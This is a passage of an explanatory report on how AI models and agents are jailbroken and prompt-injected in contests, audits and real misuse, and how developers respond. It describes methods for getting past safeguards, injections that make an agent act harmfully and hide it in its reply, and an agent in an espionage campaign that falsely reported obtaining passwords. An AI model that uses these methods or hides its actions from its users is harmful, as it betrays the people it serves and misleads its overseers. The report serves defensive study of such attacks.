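OpenAI has made large-scale use of the lesson about training from image recognition. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and a group of defending models against one another. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. It found working attacks on OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and in scenarios from a public contest it found more than human red-teamers had.

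OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues describe as its most robust model to date against prompt injection, but they say that robustness "remains far from solved". Training of this kind protects best against attacks that the attacking model can find, and the results for Gemini 4 Argon show how much a stronger attacker can change the outcome.

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. An agent with one of these defences plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so the material cannot add new actions. This limits the tasks the agent can do, because many jobs require an agent to decide what to do next based on what it has just read.

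### From the laboratory to released systems

Experiments with adaptive attackers come closer than static tests to measuring σ, the probability that a hostile user succeeds. But each estimate applies only to the attacker, budget and defences tested. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, and Deep and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety filters for their main tests. None of the automated attackers risked prosecution or the loss of an account. Real attackers might therefore succeed less often than these experiments suggest.

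Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer protections in place. Their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, and an attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2. The lower rates don't show how much the outer protections contributed, because this test also used a different attacking model, different scenarios and a much smaller budget.

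Laboratory results can also understate the danger, because an attacker can return with a better model months after the researchers' budget has run out. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's prompt injections also succeeded outside the laboratory, against real systems including an AI-powered vending machine.

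## Competitions and independent tests of released models

In many laboratory experiments, researchers switch off a product's outer protections to study one defence at a time. Outsiders can also attack the models that companies offer to the public. Some compete for prize money, others run the same attacks on several companies' models, and auditors for the US Congress have tested models in secret. These tests cover many more models than the laboratory studies, but their definitions of success differ.

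### The 2025 agent contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, ran a public contest to break AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it along with several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents powered by 22 models.

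The contest had 44 scenarios. In each, an agent had a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants tried to make it break a particular rule. For example, they tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. AI judges scored the results, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

The contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4 per cent of attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour they tried to provoke. The organisers report a higher average, 12.7 per cent, because they count successes per session, and a session can include several attempts. By that measure, prompt injections worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for instructions typed into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. A developer who tests an agent only against hostile users could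 therefore miss most of the danger.

Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. The researchers ran 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One try provoked 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries provoked nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were the most likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. These figures apply to someone who copies proven attacks, and someone starting from nothing would do worse.

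Larger models were not reliably better at resisting manipulation. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to manipulate. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

### Later contests

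In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a harder contest, in which contestants had to write prompt injections that made an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept its final reply from revealing this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

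The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

These rates are lower than the rate of harmful actions because the attack also had to be hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply met the contest's other conditions in only about half of those cases. An honest report afterwards does little to help a user whose agent has already sent money to a stranger.

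Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single planted message, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers know that much. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them more vulnerable. But the average success rate includes beginners' failed attempts, and a skilled attacker with more time could exceed it.

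The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5, which matches what Hofer and colleagues found for GPT-5. An attacker therefore gains more from practising on a well-defended model than on a weak one, and doing so gives the well-defended model's developer a chance to notice the attacks.

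One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single contestant submitted all 63 versions of it. A developer's own red team, or a contest without this person, could easily have missed the idea.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. A larger round followed in October, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked agents running in the software that companies use for their real products. Some developers also offer their own bounties, as Anthropic has done for breaking its Constitutional Classifiers.

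In another contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, people attacked 24 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, lists success rates per attempt from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range is as wide as in the contest a year earlier, but the two had different tasks and entrants, so the figures do not show whether models improved.

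Contests depend on capable volunteers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A falling attack success rate could therefore partly reflect a shortage of skilled contestants. Contestants are also drawn by prizes and have permission to attack, so contests don't measure how well the threat of a ban or prosecution deters people.

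### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, designed a test in which every model faces the same attacks, which a contest cannot ensure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran one set of jailbreaks against leading models from four companies in June and July 2026.

The researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks, so they used two strategies to choose which to try. In the random search, a program drew 1,000 combinations without regard to which techniques usually work. In the expert-guided search, one experienced red-teamer put together 500.

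The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the full 72. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain, even if it fails in the others.

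| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | >$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | >$14,000 |

Against the two weaker models, expertise greatly raised the share of universal attacks, from about 6 to 77 per cent for Grok 4.5 and from about 2 to 46 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks did best against the same models and in the same domains as the random ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks on known weak points more effective and does not uncover new ones. However, the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal new weak points.

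The researchers also tested earlier models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In biology, the expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

Three automated judges had to agree before an attack counted as a success. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judges counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher. The judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. On correctness, Timm and colleagues rely on Zhu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks reduce strong models' accuracy only slightly.

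### What the prices mean

The averages of $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent on queries to each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, but has to check that it works reliably. The report therefore includes a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about a hundred before settling on one. The expected cost is roughly

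price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds.

A correction raises the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because they then include fewer distinct attacks. With this correction, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds for the averages but not for Gemini's corrected estimate. The correction does not change the order of the models.

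Neither figure applies to biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The full report contradicts this, since neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

When a search finds no candidates that work, the researchers use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the success rate. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, that limit is 3 in 1,000. At that rate an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average, and the figure after the ">" sign is the cost of doing so. The true rate may be much lower, which would make the search more expensive, or zero, in which case no amount of money would be enough. The figure is therefore the lowest average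 cost consistent with the test. Grok 4.5 in biology and Claude Fable 5 in every domain have the same figure, $14,200, so it doesn't show which model is stronger.

The lower bound also applies only to someone who draws attacks at random from this collection. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, which they regard as especially effective against the strongest models. One such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past Anthropic's guards in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and OpenAI's search found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Someone who uses a better method, or learns of a working jailbreak from someone else, might pay far less than $14,200.

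In another respect, the estimates may be too low, because they include the price of queries but not the effort of replacing accounts that a company closes. They also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build.

### A minimal standard and a model that falls far below it

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues chose attacks that other companies' released products already withstand, so a developer whose model fails cannot claim that stopping them is an unsolved problem.

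Their advice to developers includes monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering its input and output separately, and testing combinations of attacks. They say that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. The first version covers only static attacks in conversation, not agents or prompt injection.

An earlier FAR.AI test found that a prominent model fell far below such a standard. In May 2026 the organisation tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged, so the weakness had persisted into the new model even though the developer could have looked it up.

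FAR.AI later used this weakness. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for the leaderboard. They had other open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models often refused even to do that.

### Covert tests by government auditors

Companies know when Gray Swan is running a contest, and a sponsor may be ready for it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did not warn the four companies whose services it tested in spring 2026. Its staff tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack, asking two of them about a bombing and two about damage to the electricity grid.

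GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four platforms produced usable plans, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them each time with common techniques. They then checked that the plans were feasible through research, surveillance and expert interviews.

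Unlike FAR.AI's test, this one covered the companies' enforcement against a user they had reason to suspect. Even suspending an account did not end the attempt. However, each service faced only one scenario, and the report identifies the services by letter, so readers cannot tell which company did better. The test also does not show how much the plans added to what the investigators could have found without AI.

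GAO's result is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests took place at different times and may have involved different models. More importantly, GAO needed help with only one plan and could keep rephrasing its requests until it got that help, whereas FAR.AI looked for a single method that would work on most requests in a domain. A model can withstand attempts to find such a method and still help with one plan after repeated rephrasing.

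The same difference in definitions may explain why FAR.AI's results differ from those of the networking and security company Cisco, which appeared two days before FAR.AI's leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88 per cent. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of its four models. A claim that a model "resists" biological misuse means little without the length of the conversation and the threshold for success.

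### Whether models are becoming harder to break

In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, contestants jailbroke some open-weight Chinese models within minutes. Fredrikson told Kahn that the best-defended models, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, took many hours to jailbreak, but that clever contestants could usually do it within about a day.

In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is good evidence that the later model takes more work to break, but weaker evidence of a general trend, because it compares only two models in one domain. Seven hours of work is also still within reach of one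 determined person.

Google's models show a similar improvement against prompt injection. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because contestants developed some of the attacks against the older one but none against the newer.

In tests from late 2026, the strongest models resisted jailbreaks much better than the weakest, but none was shown to be secure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the chance is 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons, compared with 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work,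 an attacker who made ten would have about a 25 per cent chance of getting biological help from Astra and 47 per cent from Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how dangerous the answers are.

Rates for prompt injection cover a similar range. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the latest International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate at about 50 per cent for an attacker with ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, that is about 7 per cent per attempt, close to the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the late 2025 contest. On the same assumption, an attacker with ten attempts at Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent would succeed about 5 per cent of the time.

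Scale AI tested six models in September 2026 with 1,849 human-written prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable help on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two stayed below 1 per cent. The article does not name the models, so customers cannot use the results to choose between them. Each prompt was a single message, although the article advises testers to attack models as coding agents that write and run programs, because real attackers use them that way.

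A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it refuses too many requests. This is a serious problem in cybersecurity, where most people who ask how an attack works are students, developers or defenders. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, is meant to account for this. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the first.

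The index draws on five sets of tests, one of which checks whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker can do with each, but a low score for an open-weight model does not apply to a company's product that adds safeguards to that model. The first version leaves out prompt injection and more sophisticated attacks, so a high score is mainly evidence that a model resists amateur attackers.

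### Who does the testing

Several of these testers have a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan and Scale AI sell red-teaming to AI developers, and Cisco sells products for securing AI, so alarming results help all three find customers. Gray Swan and Scale AI also have a reason not to offend the developers that hire them, and Gray Swan's contests rely on those developers for prize money. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Dziemian and colleagues' paper, and those companies' models were among the 13 attacked.

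As a precaution, the organisers of the late 2025 contest showed contestants the models under random names, which made it hard to favour or target one company. The researchers also shared the full data with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Scale AI did not name its six models, but this gives readers no comparable protection.

Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop AI models. Gray Swan, Scale AI and Cisco are among the other supporters. GAO and the UK institute have nothing to sell, although the institute depends on developers for early access to models and for special versions of their safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, sent the companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses.

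The testers' interests don't make their results wrong. Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Scale AI used different attacks and judges, and all found large differences between models, so this broad pattern doesn't depend on any one tester.

### Stronger models in an uneven market

The results support two readings. The first is that safeguards work when companies invest in them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 combinations of public techniques, hundreds of which worked against Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues attribute the two models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is progress since 2024, when a clever amateur could usually get past either company's safeguards in a day.

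On the second reading, this progress gives the public limited protection, because an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. FAR.AI takes this view in the subtitle of its announcement, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Oathout and colleagues use the same reasoning to make a case against excessive caution. They argue that a closed model that refuses to explain a common security tool protects nobody, because an attacker will get the answer from a more permissive one.

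The second reading is persuasive when a less protected model can do what the attacker wants. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their makers' flagship models when FAR.AI tested them, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to Help Net Security's summary. But for tasks that only the most capable models can do, an attacker has no equally good alternative, so strong safeguards on those models deny the help or delay it until a less protected model catches up.

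Prompt injection is different because the victim, not the attacker, chooses the model. A company whose agents run on a model with an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent benefits even if its competitors use one with a rate of 8.5 per cent. It still needs other protection if its agents read thousands of messages a day. If an attacker could plant 1,000 injections as good as the average contest entry, and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, about five would succeed.

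## What monitoring after release catches, and when

Contestants and auditors attack a model to test it, but criminals and spies do it to get something they want, and often only the company that runs the model can see them at work. Misuse reports published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show that review after release can stop serious operations, although many of them had reached their targets by then.

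### What only review can see

Reviewers can observe what attackers do, which red-teamers have to guess. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers used API keys (credentials that let a program use a model) they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. Others bought access from resellers that serve countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. A red-teaming contest that gives every entrant an account would not reveal either practice.

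A developer may also see an operation while its organisers are still preparing it. A social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign only when the posts appear, but an AI company can see people planning it and writing the material. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

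Google reports another early discovery, the first exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented this. But the discovery may not have come from monitoring a model, because Google Threat Intelligence Group also learns from investigations at hacked companies and from its own research (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026).

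Detecting one case of misuse can protect many people, because the developer can use it to improve safeguards for all its users and to warn other companies. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Anthropic then found and removed an account on its own service that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

### From signal to notice

After a first signal, investigators work out what the user was doing and which other accounts belong to the same people. The company then bans those accounts, changes its safeguards and may notify victims, the authorities and other developers.

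Much of the delay in detecting misuse can occur before there is any signal. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers while evading European trade controls. The buyer asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are all ordinary office work. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

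Investigation takes time because the first account found is often a small part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. That operation was built around a supposed community of experts in Israel, with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. Banning the first account immediately may alert the others, but waiting allows the misuse to continue.

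Building and testing a fix then adds more delay, and public notice can take even longer. In the two best-known cases from 2025, about two months passed between detection and publication, though Anthropic privately shared information with some of those who needed it.

### Two attacks in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks and steal data, then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude Code helped with the break-ins, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

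Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, and shared technical details with partners. The August report does not give the date when the operation began or when Anthropic noticed it, but a later report dates the discovery to June.

That later report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a more automated attack by a group that Anthropic says was sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

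Anthropic detected the espionage in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic does not say when the group started.

In both cases, the attackers misled the model about their purpose. Anthropic says the espionage group escaped notice for long enough to launch its campaign, and that its sustained activity eventually led to its detection. A shorter attack might therefore have gone unnoticed. The bans may also have come too late to end the spying, because Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some networks.

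### Cases from 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in the fifth of six categories for how far propaganda spreads. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

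OpenAI saw only part of the Russian operation. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Much of what the centre published appears to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The table shows what the reports reveal about timing. The cases without a named source come from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

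| Case | Start of misuse | Detection or ban | Known reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (Anthropic) | Not stated | Detected in June 2025 | At least 17 organisations in a month | Bans, new classifier, details shared with partners |
| Espionage (Anthropic) | Not stated | Detected in mid-September 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Bans and notices during a ten-day investigation |
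| Fake news sites for hire | Mid-2025 | First signs on 11 September 2025, ban in December or later | About 70 sites and 8,913 articles, with little real engagement | Bans, new detection methods |
| Political hacking with stolen keys | Spring 2026 | Date not stated; campaign ran for a month | At least 14 of 42 targets breached | Campaign disrupted, safeguards strengthened |
| Deceptive dating apps | Not stated | Activity found in April 2026 | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Bans, warnings to other companies |
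| Software for armed drone swarms | Mid-May 2026 | Ban by August 2026 | Tests in simulation and on real circuit boards | Bans, stronger safeguards |
| Covert platform for virus researchers | Not stated | Blocked request and bans in May 2026 | Dozens of researchers | Bans, warnings to other developers and authorities |
| Russian front organisation (OpenAI) | May 2026 or earlier | Bans announced on 8 October 2026 | Fifth of six categories for spread | Bans, information shared with authorities |
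| Articles under false names (OpenAI) | Not stated | Bans announced on 8 October 2026 | Almost 100 articles | Bans, information shared with authorities |

None of these cases has exact dates for both the start of the misuse and the ban, so the full delay is unknown. The available dates suggest that misuse often continued for weeks or months. For example, Anthropic banned the developers of the drone software after at most three and a half months of misuse.

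Some of these delays did little harm. The fake news sites had attracted few real readers when Anthropic acted, and the drone software was still being tested. A similar delay matters much more when an attacker can steal a company's data in an afternoon.

### When the attack is faster than the review

Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took one software company's data in bulk within hours of entering its systems. In another attack, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A different criminal used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

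The ShinyHunters affiliates also used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks. Working without a break, they could have attacked 168 organisations in that time, one after another, at three hours each. Real attackers run out of easy targets long before that, but a review that takes weeks would still come too late to prevent most of the thefts.

Agents also make mistakes that slow attackers down. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained working passwords when it had not, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the problem should matter less as models improve.

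Developers can save time by letting programs act before a person investigates, but this only works when the programs recognise the misuse. In the virus case, a classifier blocked the researchers' requests, and Anthropic investigated afterwards. Its August 2025 report also lists the automatic disruption of a North Korean campaign to distribute malware.

### The Grok images

Companies sometimes take days to stop abuse even when it is public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in sexual poses or with little clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated at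 least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

Regulators in several countries responded before the company had introduced its main restrictions:

| Date in January 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 2 | India's technology ministry orders X to review Grok and remove unlawful material |
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image generation in public replies to paying users |
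| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok will no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The campaign group estimated that Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so each day the company took to decide mattered a great deal. Better detection would not have helped much, because anyone on X could see the images. After the restrictions of 14 January, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people who had not consented.

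Many users simply asked for the images, so the case is better evidence of weak safeguards than of skilled manipulation. It also shows that outside pressure can make a company act. Regulation was slower. The EU's rule requiring safeguards against such images did not apply until 2 December 2026, eleven months after the abuse.

### Blocking a family of attacks

The strongest technical argument for review is that a developer may be able to block many attacks after seeing one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through and tested how well a developer could adapt after seeing a few examples.

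The researchers started with examples of several jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote many variations on each example, and the researchers compared five ways of using these variations to update the defence. The best was to train a guard on them so that it would recognise the strategy, not just the original prompt.

Given one example of each strategy, this guard reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples. For an attack that had worked 48 per cent of the time, these reductions would bring the success rate below 0.2 and 3.2 per cent respectively. The results depended on the number and quality of the variations the model wrote.

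These numbers are encouraging, but the method needs an example to start from, and someone may already have been harmed by the time the developer has one. The more varied test attacks represented attackers who modify a known attack, but a real attacker can keep modifying it after each update or switch to a different one. The later experiments by Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers often defeat a guard that blocks familiar attacks.

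Developers now routinely respond this way, as OpenAI did with the universal jailbreaks reported in GPT-5.6. Anthropic builds detectors from the behaviour of the operations it bans. Neither company has published figures like those in *Rapid Response* for real attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical fix takes or how many variants it stops.

### Attackers who come back

A ban removes an account, but the person behind it can often open another. After Anthropic shut down the platform for virus researchers in May 2026, its operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. In Bangladesh, one person producing fake news rotated through 29 accounts.

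Large organisations can replace accounts on a much greater scale. Anthropic says people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models to copy its abilities. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the users quickly moved to another. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from this campaign between May and July 2026.

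Developers can make it harder for banned users to return by checking identities and looking for links between accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned existing accounts and blocked new registrations in a case involving scammers in Cambodia. Stolen API keys make attackers harder to keep out because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, and an immediate ban can cut off the victim.

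Safeguards that fail to keep someone out may still reduce the harm. Anthropic found a researcher who had spent several weeks planning potentially dangerous experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on its stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. The company estimates that these provided limited help, mainly with data analysis and planning. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards here, but a weaker model would plausibly have been less useful.

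### What the reports leave out

Threat reports contain only misuse that somebody detected, and companies choose which of those cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The reports therefore cannot show what share of misuse a company catches. A longer report next year could mean that misuse increased, detection improved, or the company decided to disclose more.

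The reports contain signs that monitoring misses some operations. Anthropic learned of two of the nine propaganda operations in the September report through outside tips, one from OpenAI and the other from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Without these tips, Anthropic might have found the two operations much later or not at all.

A deliberate search can find cases that a company might never learn about by waiting for alerts. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

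Each developer also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models for different stages of their work. The dating-app network described by Anthropic used Claude for conversations, another model for suggested replies and a third for images. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, with no sign of how the apps made money or deceived people.

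Public incident records add cases that companies don't disclose, but only when someone notices the harm and connects it to AI. The victims of a data theft may never learn that the thief used an AI agent. Sexualised images on a public website are far more likely to enter the record than a successful espionage operation.

Developers could estimate how much they miss by having testers carry out realistic misuse without warning the monitoring team. Wang and colleagues proposed red-teaming the monitoring system in this way, and GAO's covert tests came close to it. A larger set of such tests would give a detection rate, at least for the kinds of misuse the testers tried.

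### Privacy and missing data

Developers often have to examine private conversations to detect misuse. Customers have good reasons to object, especially if they work with medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Some developers therefore offer zero data retention, which means they do not keep the content of requests and answers. This protects confidential work but leaves investigators with much less evidence.

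The platform for virus researchers used such a service to hide its users' content, and its users continued to reach Claude through similar services after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires some data retention and identity checks on users. These would help investigators, but the company's own cases show that their findings can be hard to judge. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions, and says it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

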